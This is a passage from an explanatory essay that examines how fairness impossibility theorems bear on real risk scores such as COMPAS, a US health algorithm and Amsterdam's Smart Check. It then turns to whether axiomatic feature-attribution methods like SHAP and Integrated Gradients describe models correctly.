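The data record arrests, and many offenders are never caught. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police had solved 46 percent of violent crimes and 19.4 percent of property crimes. If police catch offenders from one group more often, part of the difference in recorded base rates comes from policing. Pessach and Shmueli (2020) similarly point out that any rule requiring equal error rates assumes the recorded base rates are free of bias. Both theorems take the recorded outcomes as given, so they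 would still hold if the data were badly wrong.

### A health score that predicted the wrong thing

Bad training labels caused the harm in an American health-care algorithm. Health systems used it to choose patients for programmes that give people with complex needs extra attention from nurses and more appointments. A score in the top 3 percent qualified a patient automatically, and doctors considered others who scored above the 55th percentile. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Correcting this disparity would have raised the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

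Obermeyer and colleagues studied the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. At the threshold for automatic enrolment, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. The algorithm predicted the cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for need. But health systems spend less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, because Black patients have less access to care. In the study's data, Black patients had 58 percent more chronic conditions than white patients, but their care cost only 12 percent more.

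*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* calls this a well-known case of label bias, in which the outcome in the data differs from the outcome that matters. The score was well calibrated for both races as a prediction of cost, according to Chicago Booth Review's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*.

Incompatible fairness criteria can't explain this harm. If the algorithm had predicted every patient's costs perfectly, the score would have met all three conditions in the theorem by Kleinberg and colleagues, with cost as the outcome, because perfect prediction is one of the theorem's two exceptions. Very sick patients with low bills would still have missed out.

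The researchers also worked with the manufacturer to reduce the bias, by 86 percent on one measure, using a new target that combined costs with the number of chronic conditions. Anyone who had taken the theorems to mean that racial disparities in risk scores are unavoidable would have had no reason to look for such a remedy.

The theorems did play a small part in the audit. Sendhil Mullainathan co-wrote both the 2016 theorem paper and the health study, and Obermeyer and colleagues mention the conflict between fairness criteria when they explain their choice of measure. Since no score could satisfy every criterion, they chose calibration on patients' actual health, the criterion closest to the programme's purpose. Knowing that they had to choose may have helped them ask what the score was for.

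### When a flag is treated as proof

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal did more damage than any other case here. Over six years, the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, according to *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an MIT Technology Review article republished by the Pulitzer Center. The accusations put families into debt and pushed some into poverty. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

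An algorithm helped select the parents. Officials used nationality, including dual nationality, to decide who was high risk and needed intensive checks (University of Amsterdam, *Risk profiling by the government*, 2026), although no theorem made this necessary.

How the authorities treated parents after the system selected them mattered even more. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the tax authorities suspended these parents' benefits, then investigated them and asked for more evidence. The authorities also had to seize enough money from alleged fraudsters to cover the cost of the operation, which gave them an incentive to take as much as they could, whether or not the accusations were correct.

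The way officials used the score caused most of the harm, and their use of nationality helped determine who suffered it. If the system had made errors at the same rate for every nationality, migrants would have suffered less of the harm, but the authorities would still have cut off innocent families because the system flagged them.

Other government systems have failed in equally basic ways. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes an algorithm in Rotterdam that ranked welfare recipients by their clothing and their fluency in Dutch, among other things. The city told the reporters that it had never run code to test whether the model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, so it could hardly have encountered a conflict between fairness criteria. Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) covers a decade of harmful risk profiling by governments in nine countries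 and argues that a false appearance of objectivity hides bias and weakens accountability.

### Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to avoid these mistakes. From 2019, the city developed Smart Check, a model that would pick out welfare applications for investigation. The developers trained it on 3,400 past investigations and gave it 15 characteristics of each applicant, such as assets and previous benefits. They left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to leave out close substitutes such as postal codes. They also tested the model for bias and shared the results with reporters.

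The city's main standard was that wrongly flagged people should make up the same share of every group. The first model failed this test. Lighthouse Reports, a newsroom that investigated the project together with MIT Technology Review and the newspaper *Trouw*, published these rates:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
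| Wrongly flagged, among those who did not need investigation (FPR) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, among all flags (1 − PPV) | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Three of the four measures show a bias against non-Dutch applicants, and the last shows one against Dutch applicants. COMPAS had the same pattern, also because the groups had different base rates. Here, the figures imply that 47 percent of Dutch applicants and 60 percent of non-Dutch applicants needed investigation. Those base rates are doubtful, since they depend on investigators' judgments and the city admitted that its labels were open to interpretation.

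The developers then changed how much each past case counted in training. Among people who had needed investigation, they gave less weight to applicants with non-Western nationalities and more to those with Western ones. They did the reverse among people who had not needed it. Afterwards, the model wrongly flagged almost the same share of people in each group, but the gap between the groups in the share of flags that were wrong grew substantially.

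In this case, the theorems were a useful warning. By 2019, anyone who knew them could have told the city that an imperfect model could not treat groups equally on all of these measures while their base rates differed. Lighthouse Reports overstates this result when it writes that reducing one kind of bias will always increase another. The theorems only rule out closing every gap at once. A more accurate model can narrow several gaps together, because all of them vanish when prediction is perfect.

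The change also had a side effect that neither theorem covers. Because groups overlap, a change that helps one can hurt another. Full-time parents had been more likely than other applicants to be wrongly flagged, and this gap widened when the developers corrected for nationality.

Amsterdam used the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications between June and August 2023, and the bias returned in the opposite direction. The model was now 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it was also more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch applicants. It led to more investigations than caseworkers had, though the city had hoped for fewer, and was barely better than they were at finding applications that deserved one.

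This failure had little to do with incompatible criteria. The city had chosen one standard, which a model can meet whatever the base rates are. Smart Check met it for nationality on the earlier data but then failed it on new applicants. The training data are a more likely cause. More than half of the past cases had needed investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 percent of the people they dealt with. Lighthouse Reports thinks this difference explains why the model flagged too many people, which a higher threshold could have fixed, but finds the reversal of the bias harder to explain. Chance may have contributed, since there were so few applications.

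In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said that it would have been very hard to justify continuing with an algorithm that showed "enormous bias". The project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. The Pulitzer Center reports that the city went back to its caseworkers, although its own analysis had found that they also wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often, the same groups that Smart Check had disadvantaged in the pilot.

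A council that represents welfare recipients had opposed the experiment from the start. It argued in March 2022 that only around 3 percent of applications were fraudulent, so running everyone through an algorithm was disproportionate. This objection applies to the use of any score, even a perfectly fair one.

### The theorems against the five checks

The fairness theorems pass the first check more easily than any of the voting theorems. In most places where people use risk scores, base rates differ and predictions are imperfect, so the violation occurs on ordinary inputs. It can also be large. The false positive rates of the two groups differed by 21 points for COMPAS and by 18 points for the first version of Smart Check, though better models could have had smaller gaps.

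The third check is whether these violations harm people, and they do. A false positive can lead to a longer time in jail or a visit from a fraud investigator. Giving up calibration also has a drawback. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that if the same score means different things for two groups, whoever uses it has a reason to treat the groups differently.

Ordinary inputs are enough to trigger the conflict between fairness criteria. Anyone who chooses a criterion after seeing the results can therefore make the same score look fair or unfair. For example, a company can defend a well-calibrated score by citing its calibration, while a critic can cite its error rates.

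A theorem explained the failure of COMPAS after it had happened. The theorems predated Smart Check and correctly implied that some gap would remain, but the city stopped the pilot because the model had failed a standard that was possible to meet. The much larger harms to American patients came from a badly chosen target, and those to Dutch parents came from officials who treated suspicion as proof.

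## How severe is the conflict between fairness criteria on real data?

The fairness theorems rule out exact equality, but no real tool achieves it. Chance alone gives two groups slightly different error rates every year, and few people would object to a gap of half a percentage point. The practical question is how large a gap remains unavoidable once we tolerate small ones.

### How large the unavoidable gap is

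Chouldechova's identity gives the answer for a high-risk label. Suppose the label misses 30 percent of reoffenders in both groups and has the same positive predictive value (PPV, the share of flagged people who reoffend) in both. The false positive rates (FPRs) must then differ by this many percentage points:

| Base rates | PPV 70% | PPV 80% | PPV 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 30% | 17.1 | 10.0 | 4.4 |
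| 50% and 40% | 10.0 | 5.8 | 2.6 |
| 50% and 45% | 5.5 | 3.2 | 1.4 |

The gap shrinks as the base rates converge or the label becomes more reliable. The ratio of the two FPRs depends only on the base rates and equals the ratio of the groups' odds, p/(1 − p). For base rates of 50 and 30 percent, it is 2.3. A more accurate tool wrongly flags fewer people in both groups, but someone who will not reoffend is still 2.3 times as likely to be flagged in the group with the higher base rate as in the other group.

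A tool can also spread the difference over all three rates. COMPAS would have had an FPR gap of 16 points if its PPV and false negative rate (FNR) had been equal for black and white defendants. If both had instead been 6 points higher for black defendants, the FPR gap would have been below 5 points, and no gap would have exceeded 6. Such labels are arithmetically possible, but producing them from COMPAS scores might not be, and would probably take a different threshold for each group.

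### Searching for fair lists

*The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2022) measured how much small tolerances ease the conflict, using a computer to count the combinations of base rates, FPR, FNR and PPV, in whole percentages, that satisfy the identity. It found 3,640 combinations with no tolerance, all with equal base rates, and 199,314 with a tolerance of 10 percentage points on each rate. With a tolerance of 5 points, many combinations remained as long as the base rates were less than 20 points apart.

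They also derived a formula for FPR, FNR and overall accuracy. If the tolerance is γ and the base rates differ by d, where d is at least 2γ, the share of all FPR and FNR pairs that qualify is 4γ/d − 4γ²/d². With a tolerance of 5 points, this gives 75 percent for base rates 20 points apart and 100 percent for base rates 10 points apart. But these three rates don't strictly conflict, because an imperfect model whose FPR equals its FNR has the same accuracy in every group, whatever the base rates.

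The team then used five real data sets, covering Ukrainian school exams, Portuguese pupils, Taiwanese loans, diabetes in Bangladesh and an American census survey. For each outcome and each way of grouping people, they looked for a list of people to flag that kept the ratios between groups for FPR, FNR and PPV all between 0.8 and 1.2. Thirty percent of the people on each list were false positives.

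They found a suitable list in 29 of 32 cases, and in 15 of these they found one at every list length. In 24 of the 32, though, the base rates were less than 10 points apart. The ratio of the odds predicts the results better than the difference in points:

| Outcome and grouping | Lowest and highest base rate | Ratio of odds | Share of people on lists that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment, by race | 42%, 50% | 1.4 | Any |
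| Income, by sex | 36%, 47% | 1.6 | Any |
| Income, by race | 25%, 45% | 2.4 | 5–50% |
| Ukrainian exam, by sex | 4%, 11% | 2.7 | None |
| Loan default, by education | 11%, 25% | 2.9 | None |
| German exam, town or country | 9%, 27% | 3.9 | None |
| Diabetes, by sex | 45%, 90% | 11.2 | 5–10% |

In all 15 cases where any length worked, the ratio of odds was at most 1.6. The ratio was about 1.6 for COMPAS and 1.7 for the first version of Amsterdam's Smart Check, so both were close to the maximum for those 15 cases.

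The diabetes result exposes a weakness in the test. A short list misses nearly everyone who is ill, so the FNRs look similar even when the list catches one group far more often than the other. If a clinic flags 15 percent of ill men and 3 percent of ill women, it misses 85 and 97 percent, and the ratio of 1.14 passes. With the base rates in this data set, the identity implies that any list that passes all three tests must catch ill men at least about three times as often as ill women, which few patients would call fair.

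Bell and colleagues also picked their lists already knowing the outcomes. They showed that a fair list exists, but left open the much harder problem of training a model to find one.

Some evidence does come from trained models. Bell and colleagues describe work by Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2021), who equalised FNRs in four public-policy problems without sacrificing overall PPV. They suspected that short lists explained the result, since public services can usually help only a few people. This is good evidence that fairness need not reduce accuracy much, but weaker evidence about the conflict between criteria, because a tool with equal FNRs can still have very different FPRs.

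### Why calibrated scores leave less room

An earlier paper had reached a gloomier conclusion. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, studied scores that are calibrated within each group. If x is again the average score of people who do not reoffend and y the average for those who do, calibration requires

x/(1 − y) = p/(1 − p).

Let x be a group's average score among true negatives and y its average score among true positives. On a graph of x against 1 − y, each group's calibrated scores lie on a straight line through the origin. Groups with different base rates have lines with different slopes, which meet only at the origin, where prediction is perfect. Unless prediction is perfect, a designer can match x, y, or one weighted sum of the errors x and 1 − y across these groups, but not two of these at once.

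Equalising even one error measure between groups can be unattractive. If nobody can improve the score for the group with the higher error, the only way to equalise is to make the other group's score worse. Pleiss and colleagues proved that no method does this with fewer errors than a lottery that replaces some people's scores with their group's base rate. On income data, the lottery equalised one error measure between men and women but widened the gap in the other, while on heart-disease data it had almost no downside.

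On COMPAS data, no calibrated score could raise the average for white defendants who did not reoffend to match the existing average for black defendants who did not reoffend. The white average is highest when the score contains no information and gives every white defendant the white base rate, about 39 percent. The average for black defendants who did not reoffend was already higher than that.

These results are compatible with those of Bell and colleagues because the tolerances differ. Suppose x and y are the same in both groups. The groups' average scores then differ by (p₁ − p₂)(y − x), whereas calibration requires a difference of p₁ − p₂. The shortfall is

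(p₁ − p₂) × (1 − (y − x)).

With base rates 12 points apart and a weak score (y − x = 0.2), the shortfall is 9.6 points. If it is split evenly between the groups, each group's scores are wrong by about 5 points on average. With a strong score (y − x = 0.6), the error is about 2.4 points per group. Equal error rates are therefore possible if calibration errors of 5 points are acceptable, but not if calibration must be nearly exact. The approximate theorems, including the one by Kleinberg and colleagues, describe what happens as the tolerance approaches zero, and they rule out little when the tolerance is nearly half the difference in base rates.

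Pleiss and colleagues suggested that practitioners might do best to choose either calibration or equal error rates. In *Beyond Impossibility*, Gultchin, Giffard-Roisin and colleagues (2022) objected that a developer could then pick whichever criterion makes the model look better. They proved another approximate theorem, that if a classifier nearly meets both kinds of criterion, then it is nearly always right, nearly always wrong, or used on groups with nearly equal base rates. They considered this encouraging for accurate models. But the theorem doesn't specify how accurate a model must be for a given tolerance, so it can't show whether a particular model can nearly meet both.

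They also trained models with a penalty on whichever gap was larger, and report that on four data sets, including COMPAS, this gave better compromises than existing methods. Their approach suggests it is useful to check whether a given tool has the smallest gap in error rates among models that are equally accurate and equally well calibrated.

In *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility*, Hsu, Nandy and colleagues (2022) tried to reduce three fairness violations at once without retraining the model. Their method sorts scores into bands and randomly moves some people to another band, with different probabilities for each group. It uses an optimiser to find the smallest changes that keep every gap within a chosen limit. The table compares this method with that of Pleiss and colleagues on new data. AUC is the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one.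 Each gap is the largest found in any band.

| | Original model | Pleiss and colleagues | Hsu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.832 | 0.815 | 0.831 |
| Gap in the share of each group in a band | 2.1 points | 1.4 points | 1.1 points |
| The same gap among people with the same outcome | 3.3 points | 2.3 points | 1.4 points |
| Gap in the share of positive cases within a band | 14.7 points | 41.5 points | 15.5 points |

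The new method roughly halved the first two gaps with almost no loss of accuracy. The third gap, which measures whether a score means the same thing for both groups, did not improve. In a second comparison it fell only from 10.9 to 9.9 points, well within the margin of error. The first two gaps would also be larger for a yes-or-no label, because small differences in many bands can add up. So the method helped but did not remove the conflict between calibration and error rates.

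### Newer theorems and a defence of contradiction

Later research examines other trade-offs. In *No-Free-Fairness*, Than (2026) studies how much overall performance falls when a model must treat groups equally by a single measure. Suppose two groups are the same size, and the best possible model is wrong about 20 percent of one and 5 percent of the other, for an overall error of 12.5 percent. Equal error rates would raise the overall error to at least 20 percent, since no model can do better than that on the harder group. Than's first theorem generalises this result to any non-negative loss. The size of the effect depends on how much harder one group really is to predict, which developers can seldom know.

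A second theorem covers tasks where a perfect rule exists but the learner sees only limited data. For any learner, there is some task on which the ratio of the first group's cost to the second's is at least 1/4 on average. (A floor on the second cost keeps the ratio finite.) This shows that no learner can always make the first group's cost negligible. Than presents the result as unavoidable disparity, but it doesn't show that the groups must fare unequally, because two groups with the same substantial cost have a ratio of 1, which satisfies the bound.

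Dai and Xiao (2025), in *Embracing Contradiction*, argue that developers should keep conflicting criteria and set an acceptable range for each. Different criteria express different people's values, they say, so dropping one silences somebody. They add that training on conflicting goals can make models more robust. Some of their evidence for this comes from image models that learn to label objects and estimate distances together. Those goals compete during training but don't contradict each other, so the evidence tells us little about fairness criteria. (They also credit Bell and colleagues with 18 data sets, when there were five.)

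Dai and Xiao cite a bound by Zhao and Gordon on another trade-off. If a tool must flag the same share of each group, the two groups' overall error rates must add up to at least the difference in their base rates. For COMPAS that difference is 12 percentage points, but the tool's actual error rates added up to about 69, far above that minimum.

### Does fairness require these criteria?

So far, every criterion has counted as something worth having. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that most of them are not requirements of fairness at all. In Hedden's example, people receive coins that land heads with different known probabilities. The task is to predict whose coin will land heads. The best possible algorithm reads the probability and predicts heads whenever it exceeds 50 percent. Here is a version with round numbers and 100 people in each of two rooms:

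| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 60 land heads 80% of the time, 40 land heads 5% of the time | 50 land heads 60% of the time, 50 land heads 40% of the time |
| Base rate | 50% | 50% |
| Share predicted to land heads | 60% | 50% |
| FPR | 24% | 40% |
| FNR | 4% | 40% |
| PPV | 80% | 60% |

The algorithm ignores the rooms and treats equal coins equally, so it is hard to see how it could wrong anyone for being in room B. Yet it meets only one of the eleven criteria Hedden lists, calibration within groups. It fails the other ten even though the base rates are equal, a case in which the theorems do not rule out meeting the criteria together. Hedden concludes that none of the ten is necessary for fairness, though a violation may still be evidence that something is wrong.

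Hedden's argument is about predictions and leaves open whether someone uses them unfairly. *People are not coins* (Hertweck, 2023) summarises a reply to it that Hertweck wrote with Viganò, Heitz and Loi. We can learn a coin's probability of landing heads by tossing that coin many times, but a machine learning model's prediction about a person is based on what happened to other, similar people. Hedden's argument therefore doesn't show that the fairness criteria are unnecessary for such models. This doesn't mean they are necessary, and Hertweck claims only that they could be.

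The coin example shows why an error-rate gap is ambiguous. Room B has higher error rates because its coins are less predictable. When a real tool makes more mistakes about one group, that group may be harder to predict, or the developer may have collected less useful information about it. The error rates alone do not show which explanation is correct, and the developer can fix only the second problem.

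Calibration, the criterion that Hedden does not reject, has critics too. In *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, Loi and Heitz (2022) argue that the answer depends on who uses the score. In their first example, Ann and Bob choose films by a score that is supposed to be the probability of enjoying each one. A good film is worth +1, a bad one −1, and not watching 0, so each of them should watch a film when the probability exceeds one half. If all probabilities are equally common, accurate scores bring Ann an average of 0.25 per recommendation. If Bob's scores are 20 points too high, he watches every film whose true probability exceeds 0.3, and his average falls to 0.21. If the system inflates scores this way for men in general, it discriminates against them.

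Equal error rates would not protect Bob. Men and women could watch the same number of films they should have skipped, but the men's films might each have had a 10 percent chance of being liked and the women's a 40 percent chance, so the men would lose more from each mistake.

In the second example, a judge uses a high-risk label to decide on parole. The harm falls on prisoners who stay in prison although they would not have reoffended. If the judge's use of the label keeps the same share of these prisoners in prison among men and women, neither group is worse off, even if the label is less reliable for one of them. Loi and Heitz acknowledge that this depends on comparing only people who would not reoffend. Averaged over all prisoners, the harm could still differ between groups with different base rates.

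Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, similarly argues that we don't regard a lack of calibration as unfair bias in ordinary hiring, and doubts that algorithms should be different. As a compromise, Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, propose a weaker condition that every calibrated score meets and that is compatible with equal error rates. If fairness requires only this condition, the original theorems no longer show that the requirements of fairness conflict with each other.

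### Changing what surrounds the score

Green (2022), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, thinks the debate should not start from the theorems, which concern only the single moment when someone sorts people by a prediction. Green wants reformers to reduce the social inequalities that produce different base rates, and to reduce the harm that follows an unfavourable decision.

The first reform leads towards equal base rates, one of the theorems' exceptions, where the conflict disappears. It may take decades, though, and a court has to decide about today's defendants. The second reform can work much sooner. If a high-risk label from COMPAS added a month to a sentence instead of a year, the average difference in added time between black and white defendants who do not reoffend would fall from 2.6 months to about six days. The FPR gap would stay the same, so the mathematical conflict would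 remain, contrary to what Green's title suggests, but it would have much less effect on sentences.

### When the conflict is severe

The conflict is worst when the groups' odds differ by a factor of about 2.5 or more, the predictions are weak, and the tool flags a large share of people for something that seriously harms them. The criteria must also protect against different harms, since otherwise the designer can drop one and lose little. A school that offers extra lessons to a few pupils from groups with similar base rates can usually keep the gaps between groups small on every criterion, and a mistaken offer does little damage.

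Law can rule out compromises that are mathematically possible. According to Green, American antidiscrimination law would generally bar giving up calibration in favour of another measure. A court that must keep its scores calibrated faces the strict conflict that Pleiss and colleagues describe, even if everyone involved would accept a compromise.

Poor records can also make the conflict look worse or milder than it is. If uneven policing exaggerates the difference in base rates, a tool that looks unable to satisfy two criteria might come close to satisfying both on accurate data. A developer should check whether the recorded base rates are accurate before accepting a large gap as mathematically unavoidable.

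## Do explanations that satisfy the attribution axioms describe the model correctly?

When a model rejects a loan application or flags an X-ray, feature attribution methods give each feature of the input a number meant to show how much it contributed to that result. These numbers are hard to check because nobody knows the correct ones. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) report in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that they turned to axioms because no experiment they could think of would distinguish a bad explanation from a bad model.

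If the axioms are a good guide, methods that violate them should fail in practice, and methods that satisfy them should describe the model correctly.

### Two ways to divide the credit

In 1953, Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a group's earnings among its members. Let v(S) be what a set S of members would earn without the others. In a group of n, member i receives

φᵢ = Σ_S |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)),

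where the sum runs over every set S that excludes i. Put more simply, the members join one at a time in random order, and each receives the average amount that joining adds.

For a model, the members are the features and the earnings are the output. Suppose a loan model gives the average applicant a score of 50. For one applicant, learning only the income raises the expected score to 60, learning only the debts lowers it to 45, and learning both gives the actual score of 70. Income adds 10 points if it comes first and 25 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 17.5. Debts subtract 5 points if they come first and add 10 if they come second, so their value is 2.5. The popular tool SHAP estimates these values because calculating them exactly for many features would take far too long.

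Sundararajan and colleagues proposed Integrated Gradients for neural networks. The gradient is the rate at which the output changes with each feature. Their method starts from a baseline input x′, such as a black image, moves in a straight line to the actual input x, and adds up the gradients on the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

Integrated Gradients satisfies five axioms, and so do Shapley values if they use the same kind of baseline:

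- Completeness: the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and the baseline output.
- Linearity: if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.
- Dummy: a feature that never affects the output gets zero.
- Symmetry: two features with interchangeable roles and equal values get equal attributions.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions, however different their weights are.

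Integrated Gradients and the Shapley calculation can still disagree. Suppose a model outputs the smaller of two numbers, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). On the straight line between them, the first number is always the smaller, so Integrated Gradients gives it all the credit. The Shapley calculation changes one number at a time and averages over both orders. In each order, the first change adds nothing and the second adds 1, so each number gets half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues conceded that it seems "somewhat subjective" to prefer one answer to the other.

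### What the uniqueness theorems prove

A characterisation theorem shows that the Shapley value is the only division that satisfies the first four axioms for a given v. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) argues that the theorem does not single out one method for explaining models, because someone has to choose v.

In the loan example, v was the expected score of applicants who share the known values. A user could instead fill in the unknown values from one baseline applicant, which would give a different v and different attributions. Shapley's theorem applies to both choices and doesn't determine which one to use.

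The choice matters because the axioms apply to v, which may behave differently from the model. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model on data from 442 diabetes patients to predict how the disease would progress. The model used only three of the ten features. The version with a fixed baseline gave the seven unused features zero attribution, but the version based on expected values gave them nonzero attributions. This can happen when features are correlated. If older patients tend to have higher blood pressure, learning a patient's age changes the expected prediction of a model that uses blood pressure but not age. Someone auditing a model for discrimination could therefore conclude that it uses a feature it ignores.

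Sparse data can also make every feature's attribution the same. If no two patients share an exact value on any measurement, learning any one value identifies the patient. The first feature considered then gets all the credit, and averaging over the possible orders gives every feature an equal share. Sundararajan and Najmi found that adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data was enough to cause this.

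The uniqueness claim for Integrated Gradients had a different flaw. Sundararajan and colleagues took it from a theorem about sharing the cost of a joint project. In their version, any method that satisfies completeness, linearity, dummy and implementation invariance must add up gradients along a path from the baseline to the input on which no feature reverses direction, or average over several such paths. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) showed in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* that the theorem does not carry over to neural networks. The original theorem assumes that costs never fall when demand rises and that nobody pays a negative share. A network's output can fall when a feature increases, so attributions must be allowed to be negative, and methods that use paths with reversals then satisfy the axioms too.

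Lundstrom and colleagues repaired the claim by adding an axiom that no feature may get a negative attribution if the output never falls as the features move from their baseline values towards their actual ones. This still leaves many possible paths, and singling out the straight line requires further axioms. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) gives several sets of axioms that single it out.

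*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves that methods satisfying the usual axioms tend to give similar attributions, so agreement between two of them is weak evidence that either describes the model well.

### Did broken axioms foreshadow failure?

Sundararajan and colleagues used two axioms, implementation invariance and sensitivity, to criticise earlier methods. Sensitivity requires that if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and produce different outputs, that feature gets a nonzero attribution. The plain gradient violates this axiom. Suppose the output equals x up to x = 1 and stays at 1 after that. Going from a baseline of 0 to an input of 2 raises the output from 0 to 1, but the gradient at 2 is zero, so x gets an attribution of zero.

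A year later, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested methods that highlight the important pixels in an image. The researchers replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting with the layers nearest the output, and compared the new maps with the original. If a map explains what the network has learned, it should change when the learned weights are replaced. They also trained networks on shuffled labels and compared their maps with those from networks trained on the correct labels.

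The table compares the results with the earlier criticisms. The result for DeepLift comes from *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021).

| Method | Axiom it breaks | Effect of random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Sensitivity | Map changes |
| Guided Backprop | Sensitivity | Map barely changes |
| DeepLift | Implementation invariance | Map changes |
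| Integrated Gradients | Neither | Signs change, but the map looks similar |

Whether a method satisfied the axioms was a poor guide to whether it passed the test. The plain gradient and Guided Backprop break the same axiom, but only Guided Backprop failed. Integrated Gradients satisfies both axioms, yet its map still showed the outline of a bird after the weights in several blocks of the network had been randomized. The formula multiplies each gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline, so the input image remains visible in the map even when the gradients are meaningless. The signs of the attributions did change almost immediately, but a user who looked only at their sizes would miss this.

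Guided Backprop also failed for a reason unrelated to sensitivity. It discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, and Adebayo and colleagues cite a theoretical analysis by Nie and others, which found that this partly reconstructs the input image. Implementation invariance could not have ruled out this failure either, because it requires equal functions to get equal maps, whereas the test checks whether different functions get different maps. An edge detector satisfies the axiom even though it ignores the network.

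*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the test's result depends on the images. In a photograph of a single object, a good map of a trained network may look like the map of a random one, since both highlight the object. The paper therefore used images with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained each network to recognise one of them. Guided Backprop highlighted the correct object, and the map for a random network looked clearly different. So Guided Backprop responds to what a network has learned, at least on some tasks, and the case against it is weaker than it first appeared.

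### Which way will the output move?

A rejected applicant may want to know whether a higher income would raise the score. Reading a positive attribution to income as a yes and a negative one as a no can give the wrong answer, even for a very simple model.

The model f(x) = x² − x outputs 0 at x = 1. Suppose the baseline is equally likely to be √0.75 or −√0.75, about ±0.87. The outputs at those two values are about −0.12 and 1.62, which average 0.75. With only one feature, completeness fixes the attribution at 0 − 0.75 = −0.75. Yet the slope at x = 1 is 2x − 1 = 1, so raising x slightly raises the output, for example to 0.11 at x = 1.1.

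Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, studied a family of models that includes this one. If f(x) = ax² − x and a is drawn from a standard normal distribution, the attribution with the same baseline is 0.25a − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1. Their signs disagree when a lies between 0.5 and 4, which happens 31 percent of the time. The signs agree the other 69 percent of the time, but a user could do just as well by always answering that the output will fall, because the attribution is negative for all but about one model in 30,000.

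If the user knew that the model had this form, the size of the attribution would reveal a, and therefore the slope. Neural networks have no such simple form, and the main theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues covers models as flexible as they are. Choose an input, a feature, a baseline and a range around the feature's current value. Then choose any two ways in which the output might vary over that range, such as rising and falling. A user sees only the attribution and has to say which is true. For any method that is complete and linear,

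specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1,

where specificity is the chance of a correct answer for the hardest rising model and sensitivity is the chance for the hardest falling model. A coin toss scores exactly 1.

The proof constructs two models that have the same attribution at x but behave in opposite ways near it. With one feature, completeness makes the attribution equal to the output at x minus the average output over the baseline. In a chosen range around x, one model rises and the other falls. Outside that range, the proof adjusts each model's outputs until their average over the baseline equals the output at x, so both attributions are zero. No rule for inferring a model's behavior near x from its attribution can therefore be right about both models.

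For several features, the proof uses a sum of single-feature functions, so linearity allows each feature to be treated separately. Bilodeau and colleagues need linearity only for sums of this kind. The theorem also requires that part of the baseline lies outside the chosen range and that the model can change slope there. ReLU networks, whose units output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, can do this easily.

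The theorem doesn't apply to the plain gradient, because the gradient isn't complete. A nonzero gradient always gives the right direction for a small enough change. Completeness, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced partly as a safeguard, makes the attribution depend on how the model behaves far from the input.

### Experiments on trained networks

Training might never produce the models in the proof, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested ordinary networks. They used five tabular datasets, on subjects such as credit approval and the age of abalone, and three datasets of small images. For each dataset, they trained ten networks from different random starting points and explained each network's predictions on 20 test examples.

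They set two tasks. In the first, the attribution had to show whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, which is what a rejected applicant wants to know. In the second, it had to show whether the output was unusually sensitive to a feature, which could reveal that a model relies on something it should ignore, such as a watermark on an X-ray. They found the right answers by varying each feature by up to 10 percent of its range and recording the outputs.

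SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. Three simpler methods sometimes did much better on tabular data: the plain gradient, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input), and LIME (which fits a linear approximation to the model near the input). All five methods were close to random guessing on image data.

The results on tabular data are stronger evidence against complete and linear methods than the results on images, because other methods succeeded on the same tabular tasks. Every method failed on the images, but the task itself may be the problem. Each test changed a single pixel slightly, which may have had too little effect on the output for any method to detect. The team had also noticed that very small changes sometimes did not affect the output at all.

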